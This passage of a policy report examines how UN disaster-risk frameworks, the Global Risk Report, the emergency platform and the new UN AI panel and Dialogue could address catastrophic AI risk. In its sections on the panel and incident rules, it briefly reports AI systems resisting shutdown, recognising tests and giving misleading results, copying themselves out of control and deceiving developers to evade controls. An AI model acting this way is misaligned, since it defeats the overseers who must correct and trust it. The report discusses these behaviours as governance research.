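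In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars had built its own values into existential risk research, and that researchers should study vulnerability, exposure and people's responses as well as hazards. They also worried that fear of particular technologies could be used to justify drastic remedies, such as mass surveillance.

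The case for starting from vulnerability is strongest when several hazards cause harm in the same way. In a 2018 paper that Sundaram and Mani summarise, Shahar Avin and colleagues break a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a means of global spread, and a failure to prevent or limit the harm. An asteroid causes a global famine only if nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads around the world, and food production cannot cope with the loss of sunlight. Giant eruptions and nuclear war threaten food production in much the same way. A government that prepared for several years of reduced sunlight would be safer from all three, even if experts had badly misjudged the odds.

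Vulnerability can also turn a moderate hazard into a global one. Mani and two colleagues showed in 2021 that fairly small eruptions could do worldwide damage if they happened near places where shipping lanes and submarine cables converge. Researchers who looked only for the largest volcanoes would miss these sites.

The criticism was partly out of date by 2021, because Avin's paper and another on "existential vulnerabilities" had appeared three years earlier. There is also a practical reason to start with hazards. Kemp and Catherine Rhodes mapped global governance in 2020 and found that treaties and institutions mostly deal with one hazard or class of hazards at a time, while responsibility for vulnerabilities is much less clear. An official who wants to reduce the risk from pathogens therefore knows which organisation to contact. Stauffer and colleagues say they started with hazards because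 one has to identify a hazard before working out who is exposed and vulnerable to it.

The reply that matters most for AI is that some hazards can adapt. Food reserves work equally well against dust from an asteroid or a volcano because the dust doesn't adapt to them. A person using AI to attack a country can target its weakest system, and so could an AI acting outside human control. Reducing one vulnerability may then only move the attack elsewhere.

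A policy that dealt only with society's weaknesses would also not influence companies' decisions about whether to build a more capable AI system and how to test it. Regulators who did influence those decisions would still need to protect hospitals, power grids and other likely targets in case their efforts failed. In 2025, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches by studying hazards, vulnerabilities and how they amplify each other, as well as "latent" risks that become active only after something else has gone wrong.

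### What became of the work?

UNDRR presented the 2023 report as a response to growing demand and said that current governance structures were unfit for the complexity it described. Little of this has reached the texts and tools that governments use.

Stauffer and colleagues had offered their findings on AI for the hazard list's update, and two of them, Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council, helped lead it. The updated list still left out climate change and AI. It added diagrams showing which hazards can trigger others, but these leave out cases where one thing makes another more likely or more severe, which is the role Stauffer and colleagues gave AI.

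The 2025 Global Platform in Geneva treated AI mainly as a tool. UNDRR's *Development and adoption of technologies to accelerate disaster risk reduction* (2025) describes a session on how technology could help reduce disaster risk, though its reading list included work on the ethics and governance of AI. The UN has addressed the risks of AI mostly through separate bodies created for that purpose.

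Funding is part of the explanation. A private think tank paid for the 2023 survey, while UNDRR credited a list of governments with supporting the hazard profiles. Donors decide how UNDRR spends most of its money, so it would probably need a donor to request a continuing programme on existential risk, and the governments that give the most have many other requests.

The field's concentration in a few countries may also limit its appeal at the UN. Sundaram and Mani found 455 publications on "existential risk" in a large academic database. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed to about two-thirds of the literature, while authors in Africa accounted for about 1 per cent. The search covered work in English, so it probably missed some research from elsewhere. Sundaram and Mani also state that Asia has no institution explicitly devoted to the subject, although they list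 centres in Kyoto and Beijing. Even so, delegates from poorer countries could fairly ask whose concerns the research reflects.

AI could still get a profile. The update's new numbering system has room for more entries, and the reviewers recommended looking more closely at emerging hazards next time. The last review began in 2023, three years after the first list, and took two years. If the next one follows the same schedule, it will start around 2028 and finish around 2030, when the Sendai Framework expires.

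## What can the UN's foresight and emergency processes do with a warning?

The UN can publicise a warning about a global risk and hold meetings about it, but governments do not have to act on the result. Secretary-General António Guterres tried to change this in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which proposed a regular UN report on global risks and an "emergency platform" that would automatically bring leaders together in a worldwide crisis. The report also called for a better definition of existential risks.

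Guterres could publish the risk report on his own authority. Unlike the hazard list that disaster agencies use, the report has covered AI since its first edition. The emergency platform needed governments' agreement, and by 2024 they had reduced the proposal to a request to "consider approaches".

### The emergency platform

The main lesson Guterres drew from COVID-19 was that the world had no forum for a crisis that hits many sectors at once. The WHO could sound an alarm about a disease, but nobody was in charge of the debt, hunger and lost schooling that followed. The UN policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), written for a summit planned for September 2024, set out his proposal for an emergency platform. The platform would be a set of protocols that the UN could activate when needed, not a new permanent body.

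Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's population and causes further damage across several sectors. He counted at least two this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 cost of living crisis, in which problems with food, energy and finance made each other worse. His list of possible future shocks included pandemics, biological agents, cyberattacks and events in outer space. AI wasn't on the list, but the protocols were supposed to work for any kind of crisis.

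He asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform "automatically" after a shock of sufficient scale, severity and reach. Governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts would make specific commitments, such as money or policy changes, and be accountable for delivering them. UN agencies would report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response but would still answer to their own governing bodies.

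The proposal had no numerical threshold like the 1 per cent chance of impact that triggers an asteroid warning, so someone would have had to judge whether a shock was large enough. In practice, the standing authority would have given that decision to the Secretary-General.

The platform was also designed for shocks that had already happened. When the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, the disease had caused very little disruption outside China, so it would not yet have met the definition. The platform would probably have started in March, after the month when early action would have helped most. A credible warning that an AI system was about to escape human control would not have met the definition either, because nothing would have been disrupted yet.

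### What governments accepted

Governments welcomed the idea in early consultations, but they wanted to know what would activate the platform, who would pay for it, who would belong to it and whether it would duplicate existing UN work. In September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement with 56 "actions". Action 54 covers complex global shocks, and its main request to the Secretary-General, which the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces, is much weaker than what he had proposed:

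| | Emergency platform (2023 proposal) | Action 54 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | New standing authority for the Secretary-General | "Within existing authorities" |
| Activation | Automatic if the shock is large enough | None specified |
| Participants | Governments, UN agencies, banks, companies, experts | The UN system, consulting governments |
| Obligations | Participants make commitments and answer for them | The UN must not duplicate the work of existing bodies |

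Governments also specified that an armed conflict does not in itself count as a complex global shock, although its effects might. They had already left conflict out of the Sendai Framework's definitions.

Critics' objections often informed revisions to successive drafts of the text, according to *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), a brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Three concerns probably mattered most.

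The main one was that standing authority would have let the Secretary-General decide when a crisis was global without asking governments first. Governments had been wary of this before, when they limited the WHO head's freedom to declare a health emergency alone. Some were still worried about sovereignty on the day of adoption, when Russia proposed a clause against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

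Existing institutions were another obstacle, because a platform run from the Secretary-General's office could have taken influence from the UN's principal organs, its specialised agencies and its coordinators of humanitarian aid. The agreed wording protects all three.

Governments could also reasonably doubt that the platform was necessary. In April 2022, without any standing authority, Guterres convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance. Six heads of state and government served as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. The platform would have made such a response faster and more predictable, but it would not have given him power over governments.

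Before the summit, the Stimson Center predicted that any agreement would leave open who could trigger a platform and who would fund it, and Action 54 did leave both questions open.

### Do the operating procedures exist?

In the first Global Risk Report, Guterres promised to finalise "standard operating procedures" by December 2025 for anticipating and responding to complex global shocks. No finished procedures appear to be public.

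At the start of 2026, the UN's online tracker for the Pact listed two completed steps on Action 54. Officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper with definitions, a map of existing arrangements and a plan for involving governments. Consultations with governments were due in the last quarter of 2025, which left little time to finish the procedures by December.

Later accounts don't mention the procedures either. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tracks the Pact's progress and assesses Action 54 only by how much money is available. When Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohamed reviewed the Pact at a General Assembly meeting in July 2026, she listed progress on AI, development finance and alternatives to GDP, among other things, but not on complex global shocks (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

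In the same speech, Mohamed described a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that was "choking energy, food, and fertilizer supplies". It closely resembles the 2022 cost of living crisis, which Guterres had called a complex global shock. If the procedures existed, this was an obvious occasion to use them, but she did not mention any.

The UN may have an internal version of the operating procedure. If so, it can only set out how the Secretary-General uses powers he already has. He could call agencies together, choose one to lead, ask for analysis and invite leaders to a meeting. No operating procedure could oblige a government to attend, share information or pay.

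The UN's way of measuring progress makes this hard to notice. The Secretary-General's office tracks the parts of the Pact that governments assigned to the UN system, and by its count, which Ponzio and colleagues cite, 53.2 per cent of the milestones have been met. Action 54 appears to be going well by this measure because a task team and a short paper count as two completed milestones. The Hyogo Monitor had the same flaw.

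Money is a flawed measure of progress too. Ponzio and colleagues record "substantive progress" on Action 54 because the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, had awarded $885 million in grants by November 2025, up from $547 million a year earlier. But these appear to be running totals, which can't fall. More worryingly, they also report that humanitarian funding dropped from $37.13 billion in 2024 to $27.60 billion in 2025, when the UN estimated that it needed $45.48 billion.

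The UN is also short of money for its own staff. Governments owed it about $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, and its 2026 budget eliminates about 2,900 posts. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the unfinished work on Action 54. Heads of state and government will review the Pact in September 2028.

### How the UN makes its Global Risk Report

The Global Risk Report is mainly a survey of opinion. For the first edition (United Nations, 2024), the team took more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports. Researchers at the University of Denver reviewed the evidence on each risk and estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050. After consulting UN departments and agencies, the team settled on 28 risks, which the Secretary-General's Executive Committee approved.

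Between February and May 2024, the UN asked officials, academics, businesses and civil society groups to rate the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and combined the two ratings into an "importance" score. Respondents also said when they expected each risk to significantly harm a large part of humanity. They rated how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five risks, chosen at random for each respondent.

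The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. It discarded most of the others because they were incomplete or the respondent had not consented. Only 83 of the remaining respondents officially represented governments, while 39 per cent were risk experts and academics. About 46 per cent came from Europe and North America, which have roughly 14 per cent of the world's population.

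"Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" came 17th for importance with a score of 31.0, but the scores were close together. A new pandemic, in 12th place, scored 32.1, and climate change inaction, in first place, scored 37.2.

AI was also the risk that people most often expected to cause serious harm within the next one to seven years, which the UN took to mean 2025 to 2031. Forty-two per cent chose this answer, but the share expecting such harm by 2031 must have been higher, because "currently occurring" was a separate answer.

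The United Nations released the second edition on 15 September 2026, with 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. Respondents' concern about AI and about the concentration of power in technology companies had risen sharply, but they still considered climate change inaction the most important risk. AI entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), which republished a UN news story. In 2024 it had been in the top ten in only two regions: eastern and south-eastern Asia, and North Africa and western Asia.

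Respondents still thought the multilateral system was worst at dealing with technology. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) gives the new preparedness rankings, which can be set beside the order in which the UN listed the 2024 scores:

| Risk | Preparedness rank, 2024 | Preparedness rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 21st of 28 | 24th of 28 |
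| Technology-driven power concentration | 23rd | 22nd |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 27th | 26th |
| Geoengineering disasters | 22nd | 27th |

AI's fall of three places may mean very little, because three of these risks had the same rounded score in 2024.

### How much do the scores mean?

In 2024 AI scored 4.1 out of 7 for preparedness, against an average of 4.3 for all 28 risks. Each of the 1,111 respondents rated only five risks, so roughly 200 people rated AI. If their scores typically differed from their average by about 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points, as large as the gap. The survey is therefore weak evidence that institutions were less ready for AI than for the typical risk.

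The gap came almost entirely from the question about identifying AI risks in advance, where respondents gave institutions 4.2 against an average of 4.7. Scores on the other two questions, about reducing and mitigating those risks, were close to normal. If the respondents are right, AI is a good subject for foresight work, because institutions are unusually bad at identifying its risks early.

How the survey defined AI risk affects what its scores mean. The first edition listed inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm from AI. It did not list loss of control, though the definition left room for other effects. The 2024 survey did not ask about loss of control separately, so a high score for AI may have reflected concern about something else, such as biased hiring software. On 16 September 2026, the day after the second edition came out, Guterres named "runaway" AI as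 one of three existential threats, as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports.

Space events had the lowest preparedness score in 2024, at 3.6, although asteroids are one of the few extreme hazards with an international warning procedure. The UN's definition also included solar flares and geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, so the score can't be read as a rating of the international bodies that handle asteroid warnings. Respondents answered in early 2024, months before asteroid 2024 YR4 gave those bodies their first real test, and many had probably never heard of them.

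Concern about AI rose between the two editions, but biorisks and new pandemics fell in perceived importance more than any other risk, and both dropped out of the top ten in every region. The drop came from fading memories of COVID-19, since nothing in those two years made a pandemic that much less likely. Pandemics face the same problem as the environmental risks lower on the list, which the UN warned had become less visible rather than less dangerous. The UN also warned that issues with less attention often lose funding.

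The answers also depend on who responds and how the question is worded. In the World Economic Forum's survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, the most common choice for that year was geoeconomic confrontation, such as the use of trade as a weapon, at 18 per cent. A few months later, the UN's respondents put climate inaction first. A change between the two UN editions may also reflect a different mix of respondents.

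Headlines can make things worse by misleading readers about which risks were rated most important. The title of IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* is accurate about when people expected harm, but AI ranked only 17th for importance. The headline on the 2026 UN news story put war ahead of every other risk, but war did not rank first for importance either.

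A perception survey is still useful for showing what officials and experts are willing to discuss. Governments rarely cooperate on a danger their own advisers consider minor, so the rise in concern about AI may make agreement easier. The survey can also show what respondents think prevents action. In 2024 they mentioned weak governance or coordination 1,568 times and inadequate information 823 times. They also rated institutions better at identifying risks than at reducing them. They evidently believed that most warnings already get through and that the problems come afterwards, as happened with COVID-19 in February 2020.

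### The Futures Lab and the Declaration on Future Generations

The UN's other foresight work is further from any decision. Strategic foresight means thinking systematically about several possible futures instead of predicting one. In *Our Common Agenda* Guterres promised a Futures Lab to help governments and UN agencies do this, and the lab wrote the four scenarios at the end of the first Global Risk Report:

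- In "breakdown", cooperation collapses, governments abandon their climate commitments and rising seas flood coastal cities.
- In "status quo", a fake video of a country preparing to attack an ally goes viral and trust between governments collapses.
- In "progress", governments share vaccines and information in a new pandemic and contain its effects.
- In "breakthrough", governments and companies repair a worldwide digital failure within hours.

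The lab built the scenarios around different levels of cooperation, so cooperation leads to better outcomes by design. They will teach officials who already favour cooperation little and give sceptics no reason to change their minds. AI appears mainly as a tool for tasks such as monitoring the environment, and no scenario starts with an AI system going wrong. A more useful exercise would have given officials a specific warning, with incomplete evidence and a deadline, and asked who had the authority to respond.

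In the Declaration on Future Generations, adopted with the Pact in September 2024, governments promised to consider the interests of people not yet born and to use foresight in planning. The declaration is not binding, and governments only took note of Guterres's proposal for a special envoy for future generations. Mohamed said in July 2026 that UN teams were helping governments to use strategic foresight and to check whether their laws protect future generations. She gave no example of a law or budget that had changed.

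### Has a warning changed a decision?

There is no clear public case of a government changing a decision because of the Global Risk Report or a Futures Lab scenario. The commitments in the report's first edition were all about the UN itself. Guterres promised a task team on disinformation, the operating procedures and a second edition by December 2026, and the second edition came out on time.

The foresight work may have had some effect. The first edition is recent, and foresight is meant to change what officials think about, which is very difficult to trace. An official who asks a better question because of a scenario will not usually record where the question came from. But the UN has not published an evaluation that looks for such effects, so the main argument for the work is that it is sensible and cheap.

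The UN's emergency processes have a better record than its foresight processes, although they mostly begin after the damage has started. In 2022 Rebeca Grynspan, the head of the UN's trade and development body, coordinated the Global Crisis Response Group and led talks with Russia on its food and fertiliser exports. That July, the UN and Turkey brokered a deal that let nearly 33 million tonnes of food leave Ukrainian ports by sea. No forecast was needed because the war had already caused the crisis. The deal depended on Russia's consent and ended when Russia withdrew a year later.

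Article 99 of the UN Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security, which could include a warning about AI. Guterres invoked it over Gaza in December 2023. The Council voted on a ceasefire two days later, and the United States vetoed it. The warning got a quick hearing but did not change the position of a government with a veto.

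A much smaller UN scheme comes closest to turning warnings directly into decisions. The Central Emergency Response Fund, which pays for humanitarian aid, releases some of its money before a disaster if a forecast passes a threshold that agencies agreed on in advance. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh passed the threshold, and the fund released about $5.2 million before the water peaked. Aid agencies could hand out cash and supplies early because they had already agreed on the threshold, the budget and the plan.

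The fund committed $124.7 million to this kind of early action in 2025, about 0.5 per cent of all humanitarian funding that year. The method works for floods because forecasters can check their predictions every season. A hazard with no record has no tested forecast, so its threshold would have to rest on something else, such as a measurement that experts agree indicates danger in itself.

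## What can the UN's new AI bodies do?

The UN's two new AI bodies can assess and discuss AI, but they cannot inspect, order or forbid anything. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the 2024 Pact for the Future. In the Pact, they also turned down an automatic emergency platform. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes a yearly assessment, which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

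### How governments set them up

On 26 August 2025, governments adopted the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. It gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China have two members each. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not automatically disqualify them.

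The agreement lasted only until February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Neither body has its own budget. Governments asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources", at a time when the UN is cutting staff. They also encouraged voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. The panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic funder. The list of donors does not include the amounts.

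The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not negotiate a joint text.

### What the panel found on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which first met in March 2026, released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warned that the gap between fast-improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that there are not yet reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

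The panel gave several reasons for concern. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can produce misleading results, which undermines the evidence regulators would rely on. Developers also reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel thinks it makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might outsmart people are harder to control.

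At the launch, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (Business Standard, 2026).

The panel did not estimate how likely a loss of control is or how many people it might kill. That is understandable after three months' work on a hazard with no historical record, but without those estimates a finance ministry cannot use the report to weigh the risk from AI against floods or pandemics.

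The panel's most useful idea for disaster planners is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. TEPCO faced the same problem at Fukushima when its managers asked for more study of the highest tsunami estimate. The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

Governments told the panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. But it is hard to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel also wrote that governments need to work more closely with operators of critical infrastructure, and it called a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers a promising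 option.

Governments also limited both bodies to non-military AI, much as they left armed conflict out of the Sendai Framework. The panel therefore did not cover autonomous weapons or military uses of chemical and biological technology. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

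Guterres came closest to raising loss of control. He said that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and that some lines could not be uncrossed. He called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to check their risks, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. His most detailed proposal was about children's safety.

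The co-chairs found four areas where views were converging, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, as well as wide-ranging effects on society.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

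None of the four mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. This was predictable from the earlier consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments with little computing power and few AI engineers have good reason to care more about access to AI than about a hazard that has never happened.

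One of the four thematic discussions covered both safety and how to make national rules compatible. In that discussion, a co-chair from Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on some basics before the 2027 Dialogue, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that work across borders.

It is hard to agree on shared definitions of AI terms. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described trying to match up different sets of AI rules. He said that under an international technical standard, "transparency" meant that a model's results should be explainable, but under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. "Incident" and "loss of control" could easily end up with different meanings too.

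### Which powers are missing?

The founding resolution gives neither body any of the powers that an inspectorate or an emergency agency would have:

| Power | What the resolution provides instead |
|---|---|
| Inspecting AI systems or companies | The panel synthesises and analyses existing research and may consult outside experts informally |
| Requiring reports of incidents | The Dialogue is a place to share best practices and lessons learned |
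| Calling an emergency meeting | The Dialogue meets once a year, and the panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Setting binding limits | The panel's reports are non-prescriptive, and the Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary |

The lack of inspection matters most for the panel's own work. The panel noted that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and it has even less access because it relies on existing research. If a company found signs that a model was evading its controls and kept the results private, the panel would have no way to find out.

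The panel's closest equivalent to an emergency warning is the thematic brief, a short report it can issue whenever it thinks one is necessary. Members who learned of a serious danger could publish a brief within days, but no government or company would have to respond. The General Assembly and the Security Council could each hold an urgent meeting under their ordinary powers, but the panel cannot call one.

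These limits are deliberate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform" and that AI needed a different model from the multilateral bodies of the 1950s. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, said in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript that the aim was to understand differences rather than eliminate them.

### Who assesses and tests AI outside the UN?

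The International AI Safety Report does much the same work as the panel and started earlier. Governments commissioned it at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

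The 2026 edition found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures in AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It described AI's contribution to the real risk of biological weapons as uncertain, because building one still involves practical obstacles. It also concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were gaining some of them. The report came out in February 2026, months before models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

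The UN panel adds a mandate from the whole General Assembly and members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, but little new science.

National AI safety and security institutes test models themselves, which neither group of scientists can do. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in 2023, and ten founding members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed an international network in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, but the network cannot order a company to hand over a model.

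The institutes mostly need companies' consent to access models. In the United States, the government's testing centre has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not specify what officials should test for.

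### Who has to report an AI incident?

Binding duties to report AI incidents exist, but only in some places:

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The company that provides the model | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure | The company that provides the system | National authorities | 15 days at most |
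| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody has to | – | – |

The EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, so the duty on general-purpose models matters most for now. The OECD's monitor collects incidents largely from news coverage, so it will miss anything a company keeps quiet. The G7 countries also support a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risk.

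The EU counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Under its code of practice, companies must also report serious security breaches, including a model copying itself out of their control. California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. It applies even if nobody is hurt, which is close to the near-miss reporting that the US nuclear regulator adopted after Three Mile Island. California's law is also the only one of these rules that sends the reports to a disaster agency.

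Unlike the international rules on disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, no AI incident reporting scheme requires a government that receives a report to tell other countries. An AI system can do harm far from the company that built it, so the government of Kenya or Peru might learn of a dangerous failure in a Californian model from the news.

Reporting schemes also differ in what they count as an incident. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, but experts at a Brookings forum in July 2026 warned that diverging methods could make it impossible to compare reports across jurisdictions.

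### What do the main governments want?

The United States opposes binding international rules. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Reuters reported that earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

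The United States is less hands-off in practice than this suggests. Earlier in 2026 the government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But in Geneva it took part only at working level, and its delegate talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. It has put more effort into its own partnership, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit.

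China favours more rules at home and a larger role for itself abroad. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

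China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July. Participants in the Brookings forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

The EU has the most extensive binding AI rules, though it is delaying some of them. Its delegate in Geneva asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Many developing countries want money and training. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

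These positions make a global treaty unlikely soon. The United States and China both worry about the most dangerous systems, but each is building its own group of partners, and neither has offered the UN any authority over its companies.

### Does the UN need a larger role?

The main argument for a UN role is that most countries have no other way to take part in AI governance. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that are not engaged in the major discussions. Many of them depend on models they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and the panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Several participants in the Brookings forum saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for these governments to influence global rules.

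A country that bears a risk has a fair claim to be heard about it, even if it has no AI industry. Universal membership could also help in practice, because companies can move to places with weaker oversight if some countries stay outside an agreement.

Critics have three main objections:

- **Speed.** The first panel report came 21 months after governments promised the panel. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown between 8 and nearly 40 times over those 21 months. The International AI Safety Report's team published an interim version about six months after the summit that commissioned it.
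- **Expertise.** The people who know most about advanced models work for the companies or for a few national institutes. The panel has distinguished scientists, but it has no laboratory and no access to unreleased models.
- **Consensus.** The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, but governments usually seek consensus on texts like the Pact for the Future, so a few objectors can weaken them. A majority vote would not bind the United States or China either.

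Consensus is less of a problem for the AI panel than for the Dialogue. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line, but they have no such veto over the AI panel's text. The AI panel's members wrote that their report reflected broad agreement and that nobody had to endorse every point.

How much universal membership matters depends on where the danger comes from. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models released in 2025, and the two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters. If the main danger is a company losing control of a new model during training or testing, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the risk, and including 191 other governments might only slow the talks. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work),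 anyone can run it on their own computers, and the panel considers the developer almost unable to prevent misuse. Containing a dangerous open model would need the help of every country where someone might run it.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike the first Dialogue's co-chairs, they must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

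## Which disaster risk tools would work on advanced AI?

Most disaster risk tools would work on advanced AI only if governments changed them, mainly to make companies share evidence and to get people to act before anyone is hurt. National contact points would need almost no change. Self-reported progress scores would fail, and so would recovery planning for an irreversible catastrophe.

### How does AI differ from other hazards?

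Governments wrote the Hyogo and Sendai frameworks mainly with natural hazards in mind. Stauffer and colleagues describe today's systems of governance as built for events with "known frequency and manageable severity". Advanced AI differs from such events in six ways, but engineered pathogens and nuclear plants share several of them:

| | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
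| Who creates the hazard? | A few companies, for profit | Mostly public and university laboratories, for research | Power companies, for profit |
| Is there a record of losses? | Not from loss of control | Not at global scale | Yes, including three famous accidents |
| How fast does it change? | Within months | Techniques over years, a released virus within months | Over decades |
| Who holds the evidence? | The companies | Scientists, who often publish it | Operators, but regulators can inspect |
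| Does it adapt to countermeasures? | Possibly, by planning | Yes, by evolving | No |
| Can people recover from the worst case? | Possibly not | Possibly not | Yes, though some land stays closed for decades |

Each of these six traits has some precedent, but AI is unusual in having them all at once. The precedents are also a reason not to rely on disaster frameworks alone. Governments license and inspect nuclear reactors, and many countries restrict who may handle the most dangerous pathogens. Disaster planning for both hazards supplements those controls.

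Profit matters because safety measures cost money. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could spend that money on a better model.

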